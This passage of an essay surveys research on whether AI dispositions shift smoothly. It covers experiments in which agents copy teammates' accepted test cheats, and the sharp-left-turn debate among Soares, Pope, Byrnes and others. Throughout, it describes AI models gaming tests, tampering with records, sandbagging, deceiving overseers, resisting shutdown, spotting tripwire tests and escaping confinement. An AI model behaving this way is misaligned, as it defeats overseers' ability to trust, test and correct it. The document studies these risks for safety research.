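The 94% comes from live teams using one model, and some problems may have made both the first cheat and the later ones more likely. Vaid's controlled experiments avoid this by planting cheats in the record. Compared with a record containing no cheats, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1, from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra, and from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna. The shift for gpt-4.1 was about 4.1 in log-odds, almost as large as the drop of about 5.0 between the releases Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in AISI's test, though the behaviors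 were different.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The difference may therefore depend on the version and setting as well as the developer.

An accepted cheat may influence other agents by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing them how to do it. There is evidence for both. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen an example, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record and were not told this. In another experiment, cheating spread even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw them, 59 still cheated.

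The effect only partly carried over to new work. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This suggests most of the change depended on what was in the conversation.

### One number for a disposition

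A model's overall rate of a behavior depends on its rate in each setting and on how often it works in each one, so evaluators can't measure the behavior in one convenient setting and extend the trend to the next release. For example, a model might cheat 7% of the time when working alone and 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. If 1% of its work is in the second setting, its overall rate is about 8%. If companies reorganize their agents so that half of the work is in the second setting, the rate rises to about 50% without any retraining.

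The overall rate of cheating can rise even when a new model cheats less in every setting. Suppose the new model cheats 3% of the time alone and 60% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. If half of its work is in teams where such cheats are visible, it will cheat in about 32% of cases, four times as often as its predecessor, which worked almost entirely alone.

A small change between releases can also become a large one in teams. If each agent in a team of 16 has a 1% chance of cheating at the start, about 15% of teams will have at least one cheater. If the next release raises that chance to 7%, about 69% of teams will. If the system accepts the first cheat and the other agents can see it, most of them may cheat too. A test of single agents would show an increase of only six percentage points.

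A trend can still be useful if the test stays the same from release to release and resembles the setting where people will use the model. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see one another's graded work. Anthropic is adding multi-agent tests, tasks that are impossible as specified, and runs of thousands of turns.

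## The case for smooth dispositions and the sharp-left-turn reply

The better arguments that dispositions will change gradually are based on how training works, where models learn about human values, and several years in which alignment methods kept working as models improved, rather than on the loss curve. The best-known reply is the sharp left turn, the hypothesis that capabilities will at some point generalize widely and fast while alignment does not.

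### Models in between

Jan Kulveit, who distinguishes true jumps from steep slopes, argues that continuity gives developers room to learn from mistakes:

1. The traits that make an AI dangerous, such as generality and skill at deception, change continuously.
2. So before any AI deceives people competently, there will be one that tries to and does it badly.
3. Developers who keep testing will catch the clumsy deceiver, and can then slow down or stop.
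4. Therefore they will probably get more than one attempt at aligning dangerous AI.

In Kulveit's example, developers train a large model while constantly testing it on "tripwires", tasks that give it a chance to deceive or betray its overseers. If change is continuous, no single training step can take the model from being very bad at deception to killing everyone. Tracking the log-likelihood of power-seeking answers, as Perez and Nanda propose, would be one kind of tripwire.

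The claim about a single step is plausible, because each step changes the weights only slightly. But tests may be hundreds of steps apart, so developers also need to know how far a disposition can move between them. In the earlier example of an agent that learns to tamper with tests under policy gradient, the log-odds of tampering rise by at most 0.1 per unit of training. Going from a 1% rate to 50% raises the log-odds by 4.6, so it takes at least 46 units. Developers who measured the rate precisely every 46 units would be certain to catch the habit between those two rates. Nobody has a bound like this for deception in a large model, and a tripwire also fails if the model recognizes it as a test.

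Kulveit does not think continuity solves alignment, because people might align each system almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand. Others reject continuity and expect a sharp boundary between AIs that can reason about anything and AIs that cannot. They expect alignment methods developed on one side to fail on the other.

### Soares's hypothesis

Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicted that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. Its good behavior will then turn out to have been shallow. Soares's reasoning goes roughly as follows:

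1. Accurate beliefs and good plans help with almost any task, so many kinds of training push an AI toward the same general skills.
2. Nothing comparable pushes it toward its developers' goals, because good planning works for any goal.
3. A capable planner with almost any goal has reasons to avoid shutdown and get around restrictions.
4. Therefore, once general skills take hold, restrictions that worked on weaker AIs will fail.

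Soares illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind. It trains AIs to follow instructions in games, to let operators remove them from a game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions. The training works, so the company decides that alignment is easy. Then one system's abilities start to generalize. Its training against wishful thinking still works, because accurate beliefs are useful for any goal, but its training to accept shutdown no longer does.

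People use "sharp left turn" for a bundle of claims:

- Capabilities generalize further than alignment.
- This happens, or begins to matter, once an AI reaches a certain level of power.
- It happens fast.
- The AI then turns against its overseers, perhaps after pretending to be aligned.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Alignment might fall behind over several years, giving developers time to notice. An AI might also pursue the wrong goal openly, without treachery. Someone who gave each claim a 60% chance, assuming the ones before it, would give all four together only a 13% chance. That is limited comfort, since the first two claims could be enough for a disaster. Evidence that dispositions change gradually is relevant mainly to the third claim, speed, and much less to the first.

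### Why the loss could stay smooth

The sharp-left-turn hypothesis does not require a kink in the loss curve. Pretraining loss is an average over existing text, and an AI that makes discoveries will face situations not described in that text. The same underlying preference can also produce different behavior when a model can do more.

Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors a desire for sex, which led to children. People later invented contraception, which changed that result without requiring the desire to change.

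Something similar could happen to an AI agent. Suppose training has given a customer-service agent a preference for few recorded complaints. While it can only write to customers, helping them is the best way to keep complaints down. Then it works out how to edit the complaints database, and deleting entries works better. Its preference hasn't changed, and every earlier test correctly showed it being helpful. The developers could have anticipated the change in behavior by giving it a copy of the database in a closed test, but only if they had thought that it might edit the database.

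An AI has to reject catastrophic options even though nobody can safely test directly whether it will, a problem that Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls "generalization without room for mistakes." Developers can test the AI with imitations of these options, but a capable AI may recognize them as imitations. Smooth trends from safe tests help predict how an AI will respond to dangerous options only if it treats them like the safe ones.

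### The dispute over evolution

Soares also uses evolution as evidence that a leap is likely. Natural selection worked continuously, yet it produced a species that soon used machines to outdo every other animal in speed, altitude and cargo. In 2023, Quintin Pope replied that this leap had a cause specific to evolution:

1. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it disappears when they die.
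2. Human culture let each generation keep part of what the last one had learned, so knowledge began to accumulate much faster than genes could change.
3. AI training does not discard learning on anything like this scale.
4. Therefore the human leap is no evidence that AI will make one.

Pope estimates that a brain updating twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers have no comparable untapped source of faster learning, because they already spend most of their compute on training one large model directly. Pope mentions a two-level training method whose inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much compute as its outer loop. Other researchers later removed almost all of the inner computation and got about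 the same performance.

Pope also disputes what contraception shows about values. People born today learn in the modern environment from the start, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than one trained system placed in new surroundings. Differences between the two runs do not show that a trained system's values fail in new situations.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes concedes much of this, including that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions, and that language models are more like humans than like other animals in how many ideas they absorb from others. But Byrnes thinks Pope explains only the first of three ingredients of human progress: people generate and share ideas, select the ones that make sense, and keep building on those they selected.

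Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev in place of evolution, who designs the human brain 100,000 years ago. She wants people to pass on their genes, so she gives them drives such as pain and a taste for sugar, checks that they behave well in Africa, and leaves. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games and birth control. People still have the brain she designed, but they have learned things that give them options she never considered.

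This version avoids Pope's objection about the two speeds of learning, because Ev's design stays fixed throughout. But it is weaker as a forecast, because Ev left her creations alone for 100,000 years, while developers can inspect and retrain an AI every week. Byrnes agrees that supervision matters a lot, but doubts that people will keep up once AIs make discoveries by themselves. The two sides therefore disagree more about how closely people will be able to supervise AIs than about human history.

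Pope does not rule out rapid progress, which could come from AIs doing AI research or gathering their own training data. Pope considers the data gathering riskier, because models get their values mostly from data, but expects developers to be able to experiment with both in advance.

### Values learned from the same data

Another argument for smoothness concerns where an AI's values come from:

1. The text that models learn from is full of information about what people want and approve of.
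2. Models learn this through the same small updates that teach them everything else.
3. Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about.
4. Therefore alignment should keep pace with capabilities, or stay ahead of them.

Beren Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), notes that reward models, which score answers during RL, are often a small addition to a language model. That suggests judging answers requires little beyond what the model already knows. Children likewise know what they want long before they can get it. Byrnes points out that someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be against making one, so preferences can cover actions that nobody yet knows how to take.

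Some evidence suggests that values from pretraining persist. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found that differences in values between language models carried over to the reward models built on them, even when the researchers varied the source and amount of preference data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites work in which language models resisted further training and drifted back toward tendencies from pretraining. This favors continuity, but bad tendencies could persist in the same way, and good ones may not generalize. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effect of training on documents about AI alignment faded as the tests became less like the training data.

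The case for smooth dispositions is weakest at the step from understanding values to acting on them. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares expects AIs to predict easily what people want, but he worries that an AI will care about things that match human wishes only in the narrow conditions of training, and that the match will end when its abilities change. Claude Mythos 5 already showed a gap between judgment and action when it continued a simulated attack that it would usually call harmful if asked.

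*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 post written at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, explains why capabilities might have an advantage here. Flawed training can still make a model more capable. If developers accidentally replace weather data with Spanish Wikipedia, the model learns less about weather but still learns a lot. But a flawed reward for kindness may teach flattery instead, which does not make the model kinder.

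Capable models also tend to correct their own mistakes. In the post's example, a model has picked up the false rule that answers involving logarithms almost always start with a 2. When it uses an answer based on that rule to model a bridge, the result doesn't fit, so it looks for the error. But if it has learned to make people depend on it, no failed calculation will show that this is a mistake, so whether it tries to change depends on what it already values.

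Suppose a model makes errors in 10% of its calculations and prefers flattery to honesty in 10% of its conversations. If each round of work exposes and removes half of the calculation errors but leaves the preference alone, after five rounds the error rate is about 0.3% and the flattery rate is still 10%. The model has become far more competent, while its disposition has stayed constant and therefore continuous.

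This reply is strong if people leave the AI to itself. But developers can also correct values, by finding the flattery and retraining the model. The argument for smoothness therefore depends on developers continuing to find such failures as models become harder to judge. Millidge acknowledges that a reward model may break down if an AI optimizes directly against it, especially if the AI is much more capable than the reward model. Something like this happened in the earlier example of sycophancy under strong optimization.

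### The record so far

The simplest argument for smoothness is that models have become much more capable while the main alignment methods have continued to work. Pope listed eight alignment techniques and eleven advances in capability, such as better scaling laws and more efficient training. He did not expect a catastrophic conflict between technique and advance in any of the 88 pairings. He expected some interference that ordinary engineering could fix, and urged researchers to measure it.

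A commenter on Byrnes's post added that each new model should be only a modest step, which would give developers time to fix one model's problems before the next. The commenter cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the compute required grows as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. If accuracy means the inverse of the error, cutting the error by 10% takes about eight times as much compute. The 20th power matches the 2020 scaling-law study, whose exponent of 0.050 is 1/20. But this rule describes average prediction error, and small improvements in loss can come with large changes in what a model can do, as the threshold experiments showed.

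Successive releases may also resemble each other because developers train new models partly on the output of old ones. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes how one model's answers and reasoning can enter its successors' training data and pass on its behavior. Even if developers select most of this material because it solved a problem, regardless of the values it expresses, they can also be selecting for traits that tend to accompany success, as the experiments on hitchhiking traits showed.

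People disagree about how good the record is. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) argues that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behave considerably worse in practice than Anthropic's descriptions suggest. It describes models that aim to look successful and barely try on tasks that are hard to check. The later setback with Mythos 5 also makes it hard to call the alignment trend steady, even if capabilities have risen steadily.

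Even a clean record would be weak evidence against Soares's version of the hypothesis, which predicts good results before the turn. Soares said in advance that success on moral questions would not count for much, and that early AIs would improve on alignment tests in ways that create false confidence. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes the related point that we have not yet faced the problem of overseeing systems whose work we can't evaluate, because people can still directly review what current models do.

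The record so far is decent evidence against the view that a sharp left turn could come with any release, but almost no evidence against the view that it would come only past a threshold no model has reached. Suppose someone starts with even odds between smooth dispositions and a left turn, and the record had a 95% chance of occurring if dispositions are smooth. If it had a 90% chance under the threshold view, the probability of a left turn should fall only from 50% to 49%. If instead each release had a 20% chance of bringing the turn, seven uneventful releases had a 21% chance, and the probability should fall from 50% to about 18%.

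### Open-ended learning as the turn

Byrnes offers a more specific account of that threshold:

1. Human abilities have grown enormously in 100,000 years with nearly the same brains, because people kept generating, selecting and accumulating ideas.
2. Language models do not yet do all of this by themselves to any significant degree.
3. They have improved because people gave them more layers, more data and better training methods.
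4. Therefore smooth trends in those improvements are no evidence about what will happen once AIs can keep extending their own knowledge.

AIs can already learn without new human data in some fields. The chess program AlphaZero could improve by playing against itself because the rules determine who wins. In mathematics, a proof checker can similarly determine whether a proof is correct. No program can immediately check whether an idea in law, business or military strategy is right, but people can often sense that an idea is incoherent, and they get better at this with practice.

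When Byrnes wrote the post in early 2025, AI had not proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. It has since proved several, so the second premise needs to be reexamined. A proof found with a checker does not settle whether the premise holds, because the AI can rely on the checker in place of the judgment Byrnes thinks it lacks. A better test would be whether an AI can spend months on a subject without a checker, discard its bad ideas, and gain a better understanding that it keeps.

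Learning of this kind would also change the situations an AI faces. Each discovery would give it new options, as contraception did for Ev's humans, and its old goals may then lead to new behavior. Byrnes is less sure about this part than about the turn itself. He thinks an AI's good motives could survive, but wouldn't be sure to by default.

Byrnes guesses in the post that the sharp left turn will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. After a long exchange, Byrnes and the commenter who had cited Ord turned out to disagree little about speed, but they differed on whether today's models provide evidence about future ones.

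A gradual improvement in judgment could still have an abrupt effect. Suppose an AI repeatedly revises its own store of knowledge, and each round multiplies the amount of useful knowledge by g. If g is 0.95, mistakes slowly replace what it knew, and only 8% is left after 50 rounds. If g is 1.05, it has more than 11 times as much as it started with. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Byrnes describes the first case: a language model that trained on its own conclusions would lock in its mistakes, build more mistakes on them, and eventually become less capable.

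An ordinary benchmark wouldn't show how close g was to 1, because it measures a model that isn't learning. But developers who let successive models learn for many rounds, and measured g at 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, could anticipate g crossing 1. Byrnes may be right that existing trends contain no information about the turn, but developers might still be able to predict it from a measurement they don't usually make.

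Partial forms of such learning already exist. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) discusses continual learning, in which agents keep learning after release. Until recently, whatever a model worked out in a conversation was lost when the conversation ended. This resembles the bottleneck in Pope's explanation of the human leap, and persistent memory now prevents some of the loss. The resulting gain is probably much smaller than the one humans got from culture, since developers already train new models on the output of old ones.

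The post describes several ways such agents' values could drift. An agent would do much of its learning on the job, from data nobody has selected for safety, and its values might change as some people's do when they are paid by billable hours. It might reflect on conflicts between its goals and resolve them in an unexpected way. Agents with a shared memory could also pass goals to one another. Tests before release would then reveal less, because developers can't easily imitate months of accumulated experience.

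The post also notes that much depends on the agent's design. An agent that stores what it learns as text leaves a record that people can read, and developers can limit how far it changes. An agent that updates its own weights could drift much further without anyone understanding how. Designs between these extremes are examples of the intermediate systems Kulveit expects, so developers may be able to study weak versions of Byrnes's turn before a strong one arrives, though they may not have long to do so. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in August 2025 that continual learning was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

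Byrnes has not become more optimistic as language models have improved. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, from February 2026, still argues that superintelligent AI will lie and steal by default, whatever today's models are like. The interview came about because the interviewer was surprised that Claude Code could be so capable and still friendly and willing to accept correction. Byrnes expects the dangerous systems to be different from language models and more like a brain that learns continually through RL. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* argues that many reassuring claims about language models would not apply to such systems. If the first dangerous systems are developed directly from today's models, the record so far is much more relevant than Byrnes allows.

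### When the first turn comes

On an intermediate view, such turns may happen, but the danger depends on how capable AIs are at the time. If alignment first breaks down in weak systems, researchers can study the failure and test remedies. If it breaks down only in systems far beyond human ability, researchers will already have had help from aligned, superhuman AIs. The worst case is a breakdown between these levels, when AIs can do great harm but have not yet been capable enough to help solve the problem.

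Three thresholds matter: the level at which an AI becomes dangerous, the level at which its alignment fails, and the level at which it can do better alignment research than people. Developers might influence their order by putting weak models in situations that encourage misbehavior, so that failures appear early, and by avoiding strengthening skills that add danger without helping research.

Byrnes doubts the hopeful scenario in which AIs help solve alignment before the sharp left turn. In Byrnes's view, AIs that make alignment researchers ten times as productive, or replace them, would need the open-ended learning that defines the turn. Researchers would therefore have to solve alignment before they could build aligned versions of these AIs to help solve it. Weaker AIs might still help by speeding up ordinary work.

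The scenario in which failures come early has more support, since researchers have already seen misbehavior begin abruptly in models too weak to be dangerous. These examples only partly resemble a sharp left turn, because none came with a broad leap in capability.

People also disagree about whether researchers could safely study a system near human level. One proposal is to train it inside a simulation, without knowledge of computers or the outside world, so that it would not know there was anything to escape from. Critics reply that developers will train their systems on internet text anyway, and that such a system might persuade or bribe someone to let it out. Later developments favor the critics, since current models learn from huge amounts of human text and Anthropic's supposedly closed cybersecurity tests turned out to be open to the internet.

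### Observations that would count against each side

The case for smoothness would be weaker if developers tested a large model often during training, with a measure fine enough to detect rare behavior, and still saw serious deception go from negligible to common between neighboring checkpoints. It would be weaker still if this happened in repeated runs and several dispositions changed together. Pope's version could be tested by picking an alignment technique and a capability advance at random and checking whether the advance makes the technique fail. The argument from shared data would be weaker if newer models kept getting better at judging right and wrong while acting on those judgments less often.

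Evidence against the sharp left turn is harder to specify. A better technical understanding of intelligence could persuade Soares that the turn won't happen, as could seeing AIs pass certain capability thresholds without one, but Soares could not say in advance what those thresholds are. Soares also concedes that skeptics may stay skeptical until it is too late, because most of the early warning Soares expects has already arrived. This makes the hypothesis hard to test in time, though it doesn't make it false.

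Byrnes's version is easier to test. Developers could give an agent persistent memory, let it work for months in a field where no program can check its ideas, and save its state every week. They would run the same honesty and obedience tests on each saved state and on a copy with its memory erased, and would need to offer both the new options that the agent had discovered. If the agent's understanding grew substantially while its behavior stayed close to the copy's, or moved away slowly enough to correct, that would count against the sharp left turn. It would count against smoothness if the agent's behavior held steady for months and then broke down once it found a better way to get what it wanted.
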